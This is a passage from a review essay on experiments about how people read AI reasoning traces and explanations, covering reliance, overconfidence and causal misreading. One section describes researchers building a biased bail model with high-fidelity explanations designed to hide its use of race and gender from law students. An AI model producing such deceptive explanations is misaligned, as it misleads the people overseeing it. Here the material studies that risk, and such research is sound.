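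People who correctly understood the information an explanation conveyed were more confident than those who didn't. But when the explanation left the information out, people who noticed this were less confident than those who made it up. A user who relies on her confidence would therefore be misled about information the explanation leaves out.

### Which sentence changed the next one?

Reasoning traces are easy to read, and people naturally read them as a story in which each thought causes the next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg tested whether readers can tell which sentence led to which.

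They first had to find out the answer themselves. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 grade-school maths problems, and split the traces into sentences, which they call steps. Then they chose a later step as the target, deleted one earlier step, left everything else before the target in place, and had the model generate the next sentence again. An earlier step s_c counts as a cause of the target step s_t if

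M(q, all steps before s_t) ≉ M(q, all steps before s_t except s_c)

where q is the maths problem, M is the sentence the model generates next, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The models always picked the most probable token, so a difference could not be due to chance. Another language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, on a scale up to 10. The researchers treated scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and discarded everything in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

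In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find how far he runs in a week. Participants saw the six steps below and the target step, "Each sprint is 60 meters."

| Step | Content | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes that James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | Repeats the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres | B |
| 3 | States the goal, the total for a week | – |
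| 4 | Proposes to break the problem down step by step | C |
| 5 | Proposes to begin by understanding the components | D |
| 6 | Repeats that he does three sprints, three times a week | – |

The correct answer is C, but an attentive reader could easily choose B, the only option that mentions 60 metres. Without the remark about breaking the problem down, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Participants even saw this new beginning as a hint. The problem itself also mentions the 60 metres, which may be why the model didn't need step 2 to repeat them.

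All 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the better-scoring half earned a bonus. On average, they answered 29.0% of the 50 questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, nor did people who already knew about reasoning traces, and taking longer over a question didn't help. Participants' expectations of how well they would do were also unrelated to their scores (ρ = −0.087), although nearly everyone scored close to chance, which left little variation to predict.

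Individual errors did not cancel out in the group. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, which shows that they were reading the trace in a similar way. That shared answer was right on 10 of the 25 (40%). (The abstract gives 42%, which no whole number of correct answers out of 25 would produce.) Guessing would get at least 10 right about 7% of the time.

The average also combines very different results for the two models. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen's, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that Qwen's traces led readers towards particular wrong steps, so that they believed a false account of the model's reasoning rather than just failing to understand it.

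### Is deleting a sentence a fair test?

The method is known to miss a cause when another cause can produce the same effect. If two people push a car and either could move it alone, removing one changes nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that neither moved the car. Another of Levy and colleagues' questions looks like such a case. Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, Seattle has 20, and the model sets up 4 × 20 in the target step. Most participants chose an early step that gave the ratio. Deleting that step made no difference, which may be because the step just before the target gave the ratio again. The correct answer was the step that said Seattle has 20 sheep. Repetition can't fully explain the result, because the problem also gives that number, but the model still generated something else when the step giving it was deleted.

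The test also covers only the next sentence, and a deletion that changes that sentence may change only the order of the steps. In the sprint problem, the model might have got to the 60 metres one sentence later and reached the same total. The researchers did not measure whether deletions changed the final answer.

Always picking the most probable token adds another distortion. Suppose "Each" has a 51% probability of being the next word and its only rival has 49%. A deletion that swaps these two probabilities changes the sentence, so it counts as a cause. A deletion that lowers the probability of "Each" from 95% to 55% has a much bigger effect on the model, but it doesn't count as a cause because the sentence stays the same.

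Levy and colleagues conclude more broadly that these models use language by very different rules from humans, but they did not run the same test on human writing. A student who writes "let me break this down" might also continue differently without that line, and nobody knows whether readers could pick out the decisive sentences in her work. They also used only problems that both models always solved, and Boppana and colleagues found that on easy questions a trace often continues after the answer is settled.

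Even so, the test was fair for the question participants had to answer. They knew the exact rule, only one of the four options was correct, and the researchers had not chosen the wrong options to mislead them. Someone who can't predict what happens when a sentence is removed doesn't know how that sentence affected the model. She may still follow the argument and notice, for example, that the trace gives 25% of 16 as 5 instead of 4, which is a real error whatever caused it. But if she then deletes the sentence she blames and lets the model continue, she may well find that she deleted the wrong sentence.

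### Rules that match a model's decisions and misdescribe it

People in these experiments misread explanations that nobody had designed to mislead them. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) repeats Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that plausible but unfaithful explanations can give users a faulty picture of a system and lead them to trust it without good reason. In *How do I fool you?* (2020), Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to produce this result.

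Lakkaraju and Bastani used bail as their example. In the United States, a judge decides after an arrest whether the defendant may go free until trial, and a program could help by predicting who will flee or commit another crime. The researchers asked 47 law students which of 37 features such a program should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most often wanted. One of its rules classed African American men who didn't pay rent as risky.

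They also wrote three sets of simple rules as explanations of this model, and measured how closely each set matched its decisions:

fidelity = cases in which the rules and the model give the same answer ÷ all cases

Fidelity measures only how often an explanation's outputs match the model's, so an explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful to how the model reaches its outputs. Suppose that everyone from one ethnic group lives in a single postcode area, and nobody else lives there. If a model rejects people from that group, a rule that rejects people from that postcode will have a fidelity of 100% while hiding that the model uses ethnicity. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such cases exist when two features are perfectly correlated and the model uses one while the explanation uses the other. Real features correlate less perfectly, but often strongly enough for a high-fidelity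 explanation to hide which one the model uses.

In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model's own rules or one of the three explanations, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender included | Jail terms and failures to appear included | Fidelity | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
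| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

All the participants judged the same model. Most of those who saw an explanation without race and gender trusted the model, even though the researchers had told them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Their stated reasons confirm that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the explanation.

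Each group had only about ten students, so the 9.1% is presumably one person, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is still far too large to be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the students domain experts, but 31 of the original 47 claimed only some familiarity with bail decisions, and experienced judges might be harder to fool. The explanations were also made to deceive, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does. Explanation 2, which included race and gender, is a useful check because students who saw it trusted the model about as rarely as those who saw its real rules.

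A student who believed explanation 3 and memorized its rules could have predicted 98.2% of the model's decisions. She would have done very well on an ordinary test of understanding, and she would have been right to feel confident about her predictions. Her mistake would show only if someone asked her about two defendants who were identical except for race. Her rules give both the same prediction, but the model may treat them differently. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining students use a tool that could answer questions about how the model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six trusted the model, though six people are too few to show that such a tool would reliably protect users.

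## Do reasoning traces make people rely on wrong answers?

Someone who misunderstands how a model reached its answer may still judge correctly whether to accept it. Like a saliency map, a reasoning trace can inform her or merely persuade her, and two quantities help to separate these effects:

overall acceptance = (acceptance of right answers + acceptance of wrong answers) ÷ 2

acceptance gap = acceptance of right answers − acceptance of wrong answers

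A reasoning trace can persuade people to accept more answers overall, and it can also give them information that widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. For wrong answers, these two effects can cancel out. Suppose persuasion raises acceptance of all answers by 10 percentage points, while information raises acceptance of right answers by another 10 points and lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 10. People then accept 20 more right answers in every 100 and no more wrong ones.

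### Exam answers that people couldn't check

Palod and colleagues wanted people to depend on the explanation, so they chose problems that their participants could follow but probably not solve. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems each from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. One problem was to find the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. Each person saw DeepSeek-R1's answers to all eight problems, four of which were wrong. Participants earned $0.25 each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

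The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only R1's answers. Another also saw R1's full reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of the traces by GPT-4o-mini. For the fourth group, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote a post-hoc explanation of why each answer was correct. The last group read a "dual explanation", in which V3 argued for and against the answer in up to 250 words per side.

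| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall acceptance | Acceptance gap (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 64.5% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 58.5% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Dual explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 57.3% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

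People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who didn't, and almost the same share of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also report slightly different figures, in which acceptance of right answers rose from 60.9% to 76.0%. The accuracies in that set imply that acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to about 55%.

### Why the results don't support the abstract

In their abstract, Palod and colleagues call traces and post-hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that both make people accept more answers, right or wrong. That description fits the post-hoc explanations better than the traces. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who read post-hoc explanations accepted 3.8 points more wrong answers, while people who read traces accepted no more.

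Palod and colleagues also state that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but the answer-only group had the highest false trust of all five groups. They suggest that people in this group knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. That may well be true, but it implies that the explanations helped the other groups tell them apart.

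They also claim that only the dual explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But the summaries did both too, raising acceptance of right answers by 5.6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 3.2.

None of this shows that traces are harmless, because the study was small. A rough calculation from the reported percentages, treating every judgement as independent, gives these differences between people with traces and people with answers only:

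| Measure | Difference (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | +15 | 2 to 28 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | −14 to 14 |
| Overall acceptance | +7 | −2 to 17 |
| Acceptance gap | +15 | −4 to 34 |

The true intervals are probably wider, since each person judged eight answers and some people accept answers more readily than others. We can't tell from the data whether the traces persuaded people, informed them or both. Palod and colleagues' tests don't help here, because they compare every other group with the dual-explanation group and never compare traces with answers alone. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison, but the paper doesn't report separate results for them.

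The effect may also depend on what the reader already knows. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they couldn't, they judged 58.9% of answers correctly with a trace and 46.7% without one. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 63.6% correctly with a trace and 80.0% without one. A trace might therefore help people who can't solve the problem and distract those who already know the answer. But the subgroups are small, and Palod and colleagues don't report a test of the difference.

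### Feeling that the trace helped

After judging each answer, participants who had seen an explanation said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer.

| What people saw | Judgements after which people said it had helped |
|---|---|
| Post-hoc explanation | 83.0% |
| Dual explanation | 72.4% |
| Reasoning summary | 64.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% |

This order is nearly the reverse of what one would want. R1 generated the trace before its answer, so the trace could have contributed to the answer. V3 generated the post-hoc explanations from only the problem and R1's answer. It might have used the same method as R1, but it had no information about how R1 had reached the answer. If people believed that V3's text showed them how R1 had done so, they were under an illusion of machine cognition. Some may have understood the question more loosely, as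 asking whether the text had helped them see why the answer was right.

The reported percentages are enough to calculate how often people who saw traces accepted right and wrong answers, broken down by whether they found the trace helpful.

| The reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| It helped | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| It didn't help | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

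Readers accepted 87% of R1's answers when they found its reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. When they found a trace helpful, they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Finding a trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right, since R1 was correct in 55% of the cases where readers felt helped and 44% of the cases where they didn't.

Palod and colleagues take this as a sign that convincing traces make people worse at catching errors. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer. Still, of the 46 wrong answers that people with traces rejected, 38 came with traces they found unhelpful. A confusing trace may help readers notice a mistake, in which case a company that tidies up its traces could remove some of that help.

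### Arguments for and against the same answer

Dual explanations are the clearest example of explanations that informed people without persuading them to accept more answers. People who read them accepted 110 of 192 answers, the same number as people who saw only the answer. But 65 of the 110 answers they accepted were right, compared with 58 in the answer-only group. (The figures imply that the analysis included 24 people in each of these groups, not 25.)

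The difference is only seven answers, so it needs some caution. In Palod and colleagues' regression, people who saw only the answer had 28% lower odds of judging it correctly than people who saw dual explanations (p = 0.032). The researchers also report a simple comparison of the two percentages, which gives a difference of 7.3 points with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The benefit is plausible but not well established, because this interval includes zero.

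The comparison with post-hoc explanations is somewhat stronger. People who read only the case for an answer had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong one (p = 0.017). But dual explanations were not clearly better than traces. The two groups judged almost the same share of answers correctly (60.4% and 60.5%), and the difference in how many wrong answers they accepted was not significant (p = 0.14).

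At face value, the averages mean that people with dual explanations would accept about 7 fewer of every 100 right answers, and about 7 fewer of every 100 wrong ones, than people with traces. Dual explanations would then be better when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

It is also unclear why dual explanations work, if they do. R1 had solved the integral correctly, so V3's objections could only describe mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of ½ or getting a sign wrong. Similar warnings would fit nearly any calculation, so they could make a reader more cautious without helping her tell whether this one is wrong. If that were their only effect, adding objections would reduce acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally. Compared with the one-sided explanations, dual explanations reduced acceptance by 6 points for right answers and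 11 for wrong ones. The objections may therefore have contained some useful information, but the difference is too small to be sure.

### Explanations written for a chosen answer

Larger studies have tested explanations that resemble traces less closely. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults a fictional AI called Theta to help them answer difficult factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each person answered eight questions, one for each combination of whether Theta's answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources.

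The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, whether or not it was, so these are post-hoc explanations, not reasoning traces. When there were no links, people rated the quality of the justifications for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7). Palod and colleagues cite a similar result by Sharma and colleagues, whose participants trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as responses with genuine ones when they saw each kind on its own.

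| What people saw | Agreed with right answer | Agreed with wrong answer | Overall agreement | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 72.7% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 80.5% | −4.6 |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 3.0 |

The gap is negative without help because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore tended to look more plausible than the right ones.

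Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, as one would expect if they were persuasive. The gap also became less negative, but the researchers don't report a significant difference between the effects on right and wrong answers. Explanations also made people less interested in checking. When the answer was wrong and there were no links, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation.

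Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.002). This is somewhat surprising, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Participants were right in 60.1% of cases when they opened a link and 49.2% when links were available but they didn't open one. People who click may be more careful, though, and all the links in this study led to real, relevant pages, which an AI's sources don't always do. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the links' benefit for those answers.

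The content of an explanation can still expose a mistake. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that skin contains more water than the lungs, then gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent (p = 0.002). Only three questions had self-contradictory explanations, so some of this difference may be due to the questions. But 69.7% is still high, given that readers could see the answer was wrong by comparing two statements in the same paragraph.

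### When people know something the AI doesn't

In many jobs, people combine an AI's advice with facts the AI never received. For example, a manager may have met a candidate whose application the AI has only read. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on this situation, in which 752 people played hiring managers.

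Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined whether hiring the candidate was the correct decision. It gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5, so fit mattered most. Participants didn't know the formula and had to learn from ten earlier hiring decisions. The experiment then went as follows:

1. For 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw only education and experience.
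2. For another 20, participants also saw personality fit. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.
3. For every candidate, participants made a decision of their own, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Each correct decision, first or final, earned $0.075.

Before the recommendation, one group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, another read one paragraph of reasoning, and a third read several paragraphs.

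| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement when only participants knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy after participants learned personality fit (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When participants had the same information as the AI, extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2.0 percentage points (p = 0.005). The increase with brief reasoning was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). When participants knew personality fit, the increases were larger (4.0 and 4.4 points, both p < 0.001). Even a 4.4-point increase is less than one extra agreement per person over 20 decisions.

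Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people who didn't know personality fit, and less accurate than people who did. The extra agreement was therefore sensible before participants learned personality fit, and it modestly improved their accuracy. Once they learned it, they had more reason to overrule the AI, but those who saw reasoning lowered their agreement by less. Agreement fell by 8.7 points with brief reasoning, 9.0 with extensive reasoning and 11.5 with none.

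Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the AI's reasoning makes people use their own knowledge less, because participants who saw it gained less accuracy from learning the personality-fit rating. This is plausible, but the accuracy gains are weaker evidence than they look, because the groups with reasoning started out more accurate. For example, if people without reasoning improved from 60% to 78% and people with reasoning improved from 63% to 78%, the second group would have gained less but ended up equally accurate. The smaller fall in agreement with the AI is better evidence that reasoning made people keep following its advice.

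Participants did not read raw traces. For the extensive version, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace to a language model and asked for three reasons that supported the decision, written in the first person and present tense so that the AI would seem to be still deciding. Participants therefore saw a one-sided justification, presented as live thinking, appear on the screen word by word. The result applies more directly to the polished summaries in commercial products than to the full traces that Palod and colleagues tested.

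In one example, the candidate was rated 1 for education, 3 for experience and 5 for personality fit. In its reasoning, the AI noted that an earlier candidate with the same experience and much better education had been turned down. This was true, and it is a fair argument against hiring. But participants had already studied that earlier case, and it doesn't show how much weight to give the 5 for personality fit. That rating is the most important fact, and a person persuaded by the argument could overlook it because the argument leaves it out.

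The two lengths of reasoning had similar effects on agreement. Perhaps people respond more to the presence of reasoning than to its length, but testing this would have required a placebo group. Chen and colleagues also don't split agreement by whether the AI was right, so the acceptance gap can't be calculated.

### Graphs and text

If mistakes are hard to notice in long paragraphs, a different layout might make them easier to see. In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned AI explanations into graphs, with short statements in boxes and lines showing which statements support or oppose others. They compared these graphs with text that had the same content, so any difference should come from the layout.

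In the experiment, 204 people worked on 15 puzzles each. Some had logic puzzles in words, such as working out from an hourly list of someone's activities when they could have gone to the park. Others completed patterns of shapes. For each puzzle, participants gave an answer, read an explanation and then gave a final answer. The explanation argued for a wrong answer in five of the 15 puzzles.

| Effect of a graph compared with text (points) | Word puzzles | Picture puzzles |
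|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | −14.4 | About +11, not significant |
| Rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | No significant change | +18.6 |

The 11 points are not a reported figure, but follow from the other estimates in the researchers' statistical model.

Graphs helped with word puzzles, and the benefit came from the hard ones, where the share of wrong answers people followed fell by 19.9 points. Each box in a graph stated one step of the argument, so readers could look for the step that failed. This seems to take some effort, since graphs reduced overreliance more among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking.

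With picture puzzles, graphs made people's decisions clearly worse. Readers had to compare abstract statements about the shapes with the shapes themselves, and many asked for highlights on the picture instead. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graphs made people feel they understood, so they checked less. People did spend less time on each puzzle with a graph (28.2 seconds) than with text (36.7 seconds). But they also rejected more of the AI's right answers, which persuasion can't explain. The gap between accepting right and wrong answers shrank by roughly 30 points, while overall acceptance changed little, so the main problem was that people lost information they needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

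People's preferences didn't match these results. They found graphs less satisfying and harder to use for word puzzles, where graphs helped, but more satisfying, engaging and helpful for picture puzzles, where graphs did harm. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either format is better than giving only an answer.

### Plans, sub-problems and plain steps

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, kept the explanations as text and changed how the model organised them. They had GPT-5 solve problems in maths, logic and general knowledge in six formats:

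- a direct answer
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- the most common result of several attempts, with the share of attempts that agreed
- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of smaller problems
- a general template applied to the problem

The researchers kept only the 27 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, so that no format would look better just because its answers were more accurate. They then planted a single error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. Because they knew where the error was, they could check whether readers noticed it and identified the step that contained it.

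The 50 participants preferred formats that gave a plan or split the task into smaller problems, but plain steps were more helpful for finding errors. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms, in which readers reported an error in a correct trace. Lim and colleagues found that people highly trusted these formats but were not very willing to verify them.

Besides making people more trusting, a clear structure can make them worse at telling a good argument from a bad one, as the graphs did for picture puzzles. Someone could then reject a right answer after mistaking a sound step for a faulty one. The experiment tested only whether people could find a faulty step, so it doesn't show how often a plan would lead them to accept a wrong answer and act on it.

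Palod and colleagues' participants most often found the post-hoc explanations helpful, but they also accepted more wrong answers with them than with any other format. Together with the other two studies that asked people what they liked or found helpful, these results suggest that a company that chooses a format by asking users which they prefer could easily pick one that makes errors harder to spot.

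## Do reasoning traces make people overconfident?

People either accept an answer or they don't, but they can decide with little confidence or a lot. A law student practising with an AI may be too confident in the AI's answers or in her own final answers. She might know that the AI gets half the questions wrong and still mistakenly believe that she has caught every error.

### Confidence in the machine's answer

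A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, but users normally don't see these probabilities. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used them to measure the model's confidence in its answers, then compared it with the confidence of people who read the model's explanations. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the option the model chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability of "true". The model then explained the answer it had already given, and 122 people each judged how likely 40 such answers were to be right.

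To compute the calibration error, the researchers sorted the judgements into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (judgements in bin ÷ all judgements) × |average confidence − share of answers that were right|

Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of 60 AI answers and 50% confident in each of another 40, and 60% of the first group and 50% of the second are right. Her calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The ROC area here measures how well confidence separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

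| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | ROC area, model | ROC area, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

People were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, people were also clearly overconfident in the AI. With GPT-4o, people's calibration error was close to the model's, but the model tended to be underconfident, while people were more often overconfident.

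These figures probably overstate how much people overrate an AI in daily use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-4o was right on 63% of the trivia questions in the experiment, but 85% in the larger set they came from. Someone who expected it to be right 85% of the time would have been well calibrated on the larger set and 22 points overconfident in the experiment. Every participant saw an explanation, so this comparison can't show that explanations caused the overconfidence.

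### More words, more confidence

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations. The shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The short explanations added a reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones had 64 to 115.

People were more confident in the AI's answers after short explanations than after the bare statement, and more confident still after long ones, with strong evidence for both differences. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The ROC area for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the data fitted "no difference" about four times better than a difference.

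Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants had read superficially and treated length as a sign of quality. That may be right, but careful readers could have produced the same result. The model gave reasons for whichever answer it had chosen, and participants mostly lacked the knowledge to find fault with them. When participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI on the same questions.

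These were post-hoc explanations from older models, so the result may not apply to reasoning traces. Chen and colleagues used text that more closely resembled a trace and found that three paragraphs of reasoning produced no more agreement than one. The two findings are compatible because a longer text can make people more confident in an answer they would have accepted anyway.

Users who matched their confidence to the model's could still be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that recent models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, though they are underconfident on the easiest ones.

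### Ten law-school questions, with and without the reasoning

The experiment by Fernandes and colleagues most directly tests whether traces make people overconfident about their own performance. Each of the 559 participants answered ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. One question asked which remark most nearly parallels Voltaire's "Common sense is not so common", and the options included "Jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big."

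Participants had to consult an AI chatbot at least once per question and could ask it as much as they liked. One group saw only its answers, another saw full reasoning traces before the answers, and a third saw summaries along with the answers. After each question, participants rated their confidence in their own answer from 0 to 100. At the end, they estimated how many of the ten questions they had answered correctly. The AI alone would have scored 5.

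| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 183 | 189 |
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of the score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Calibration bias | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |
| ROC area | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |

All three groups considerably overestimated their own performance. People who saw full traces overestimated it most, and significantly more than people who saw only answers (p = 0.003). They also had worse Brier scores than both other groups. Fernandes and colleagues had instead predicted that both kinds of trace would raise scores and that summaries would help people judge their own performance most accurately.

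### Lower scores, not higher confidence

The obvious reading is that full traces made people think more highly of their performance, but the self-estimates rule out any large effect of that kind. The increase in overestimation can be split into two parts:

change in overestimation = change in estimate − change in score = (7.91 − 7.92) − (5.46 − 6.18) = −0.01 + 0.72 = 0.71

(The published averages differ by 0.70 because of rounding.) Practically all of the extra overestimation came from lower scores.

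The ratings after each question agree with this. Adding accuracy back to the calibration bias gives mean confidence:

- answer only: 0.189 + 0.618 = 0.807
- full trace: 0.265 + 0.546 = 0.811
- summary: 0.222 + 0.611 = 0.833

The directly reported averages were 80.7, 81.1 and 83.3 out of 100, and they did not differ significantly (p = 0.13). Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless write that traces, and full traces in particular, inflate people's confidence in their own performance. They actually found that people with full traces did worse and were no less confident.

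That is still a failure of self-assessment, since people who get fewer questions right should be less confident. But the failure wasn't specific to traces. In every group, people's estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.10. If people estimate about eight whatever they score, anything that lowers their scores, such as harder questions or a noisy room, will increase overestimation.

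People with full traces may have sensed that they were struggling, but the traces may have restored the confidence they would otherwise have lost. Testing this would require a group that did equally badly without traces. The study also can't rule out a small effect on self-estimates. A rough calculation from the reported averages and standard deviations puts the difference between the full-trace and answer-only groups between −0.35 and 0.33 questions.

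### A different model and an extra button

It is also unclear whether the traces lowered the scores, because the full-trace group used a different model. The two models did equally well on the chosen questions, but one model's wrong answers could still have been more convincing than the other's. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, and a model that gets the same five questions right at first may be worse at explaining a point or correcting itself later.

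Fernandes and colleagues made the full-trace group press a button to see the AI's answer, so that people would think for themselves first. They argue that this should have helped, so the true harm from traces might be even larger. But the button could also have lowered scores, because someone who stopped at the trace could have misjudged which answer it led to and missed a right answer that the other groups saw automatically.

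Another explanation, based on participants' comments, is that people with full traces handed more of the work to the AI. In that group, 65 of 183 people used it mainly as a source of answers, compared with 52 of 189 in the summary group. Someone who copied every answer would have scored 5, so more copying would pull the average down towards 5. But the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the researchers did not analyse the answer-only group's comments in this way. Another 19 people found the full traces a burden, and one asked the AI to "dumb it down".

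### The same model with a summary

The comparison between summaries and answers alone avoids both problems, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button.

| | Answer only | Summary | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 0.64 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 1.96 | 0.55 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 0.011 |
| Interest, excitement and novelty (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | < 0.001 |

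People who saw summaries trusted the AI more and enjoyed using it more, but scored no better, so their higher trust had no basis in better results. The increase in trust was modest, at 0.22 points on a five-point scale. It could also have another cause, because only the groups shown reasoning rated its usefulness after each of the ten questions, and this may have influenced how they rated the AI at the end.

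The summary group was 2.6 points more confident in its own answers than the answer-only group. Taken alone, this difference has a rough 95% interval of 0.1 to 5.1. But the overall test across the three groups was not significant, so the difference is at most weak evidence that summaries raise confidence.

The groups that saw reasoning also rated their confidence in the AI's answer after each question. Their ratings averaged 78 out of 100 with full traces and 77 with summaries, although the AI alone got only half of the questions right. The answer-only group didn't give this rating, so the study can't show whether seeing reasoning made people more confident in the AI.

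### Overconfidence without a trace

People overestimate their performance with AI help even when they see no trace. In an earlier experiment, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 LSAT problems with an AI. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which reviews that work, participants scored about 3 points higher than a norm for people without AI, but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. That is a fifth of the test, and the answer-only group in the later experiment overestimated by a similar share.

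But AI help doesn't always worsen calibration. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to language models were more confident than novices without them, but also more accurate. Both groups were badly overconfident, though the group with models was somewhat less so. When novices said they were 100% sure, their accuracy averaged about 45% with models and 35% without.

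### Does easy reading feel like knowing?

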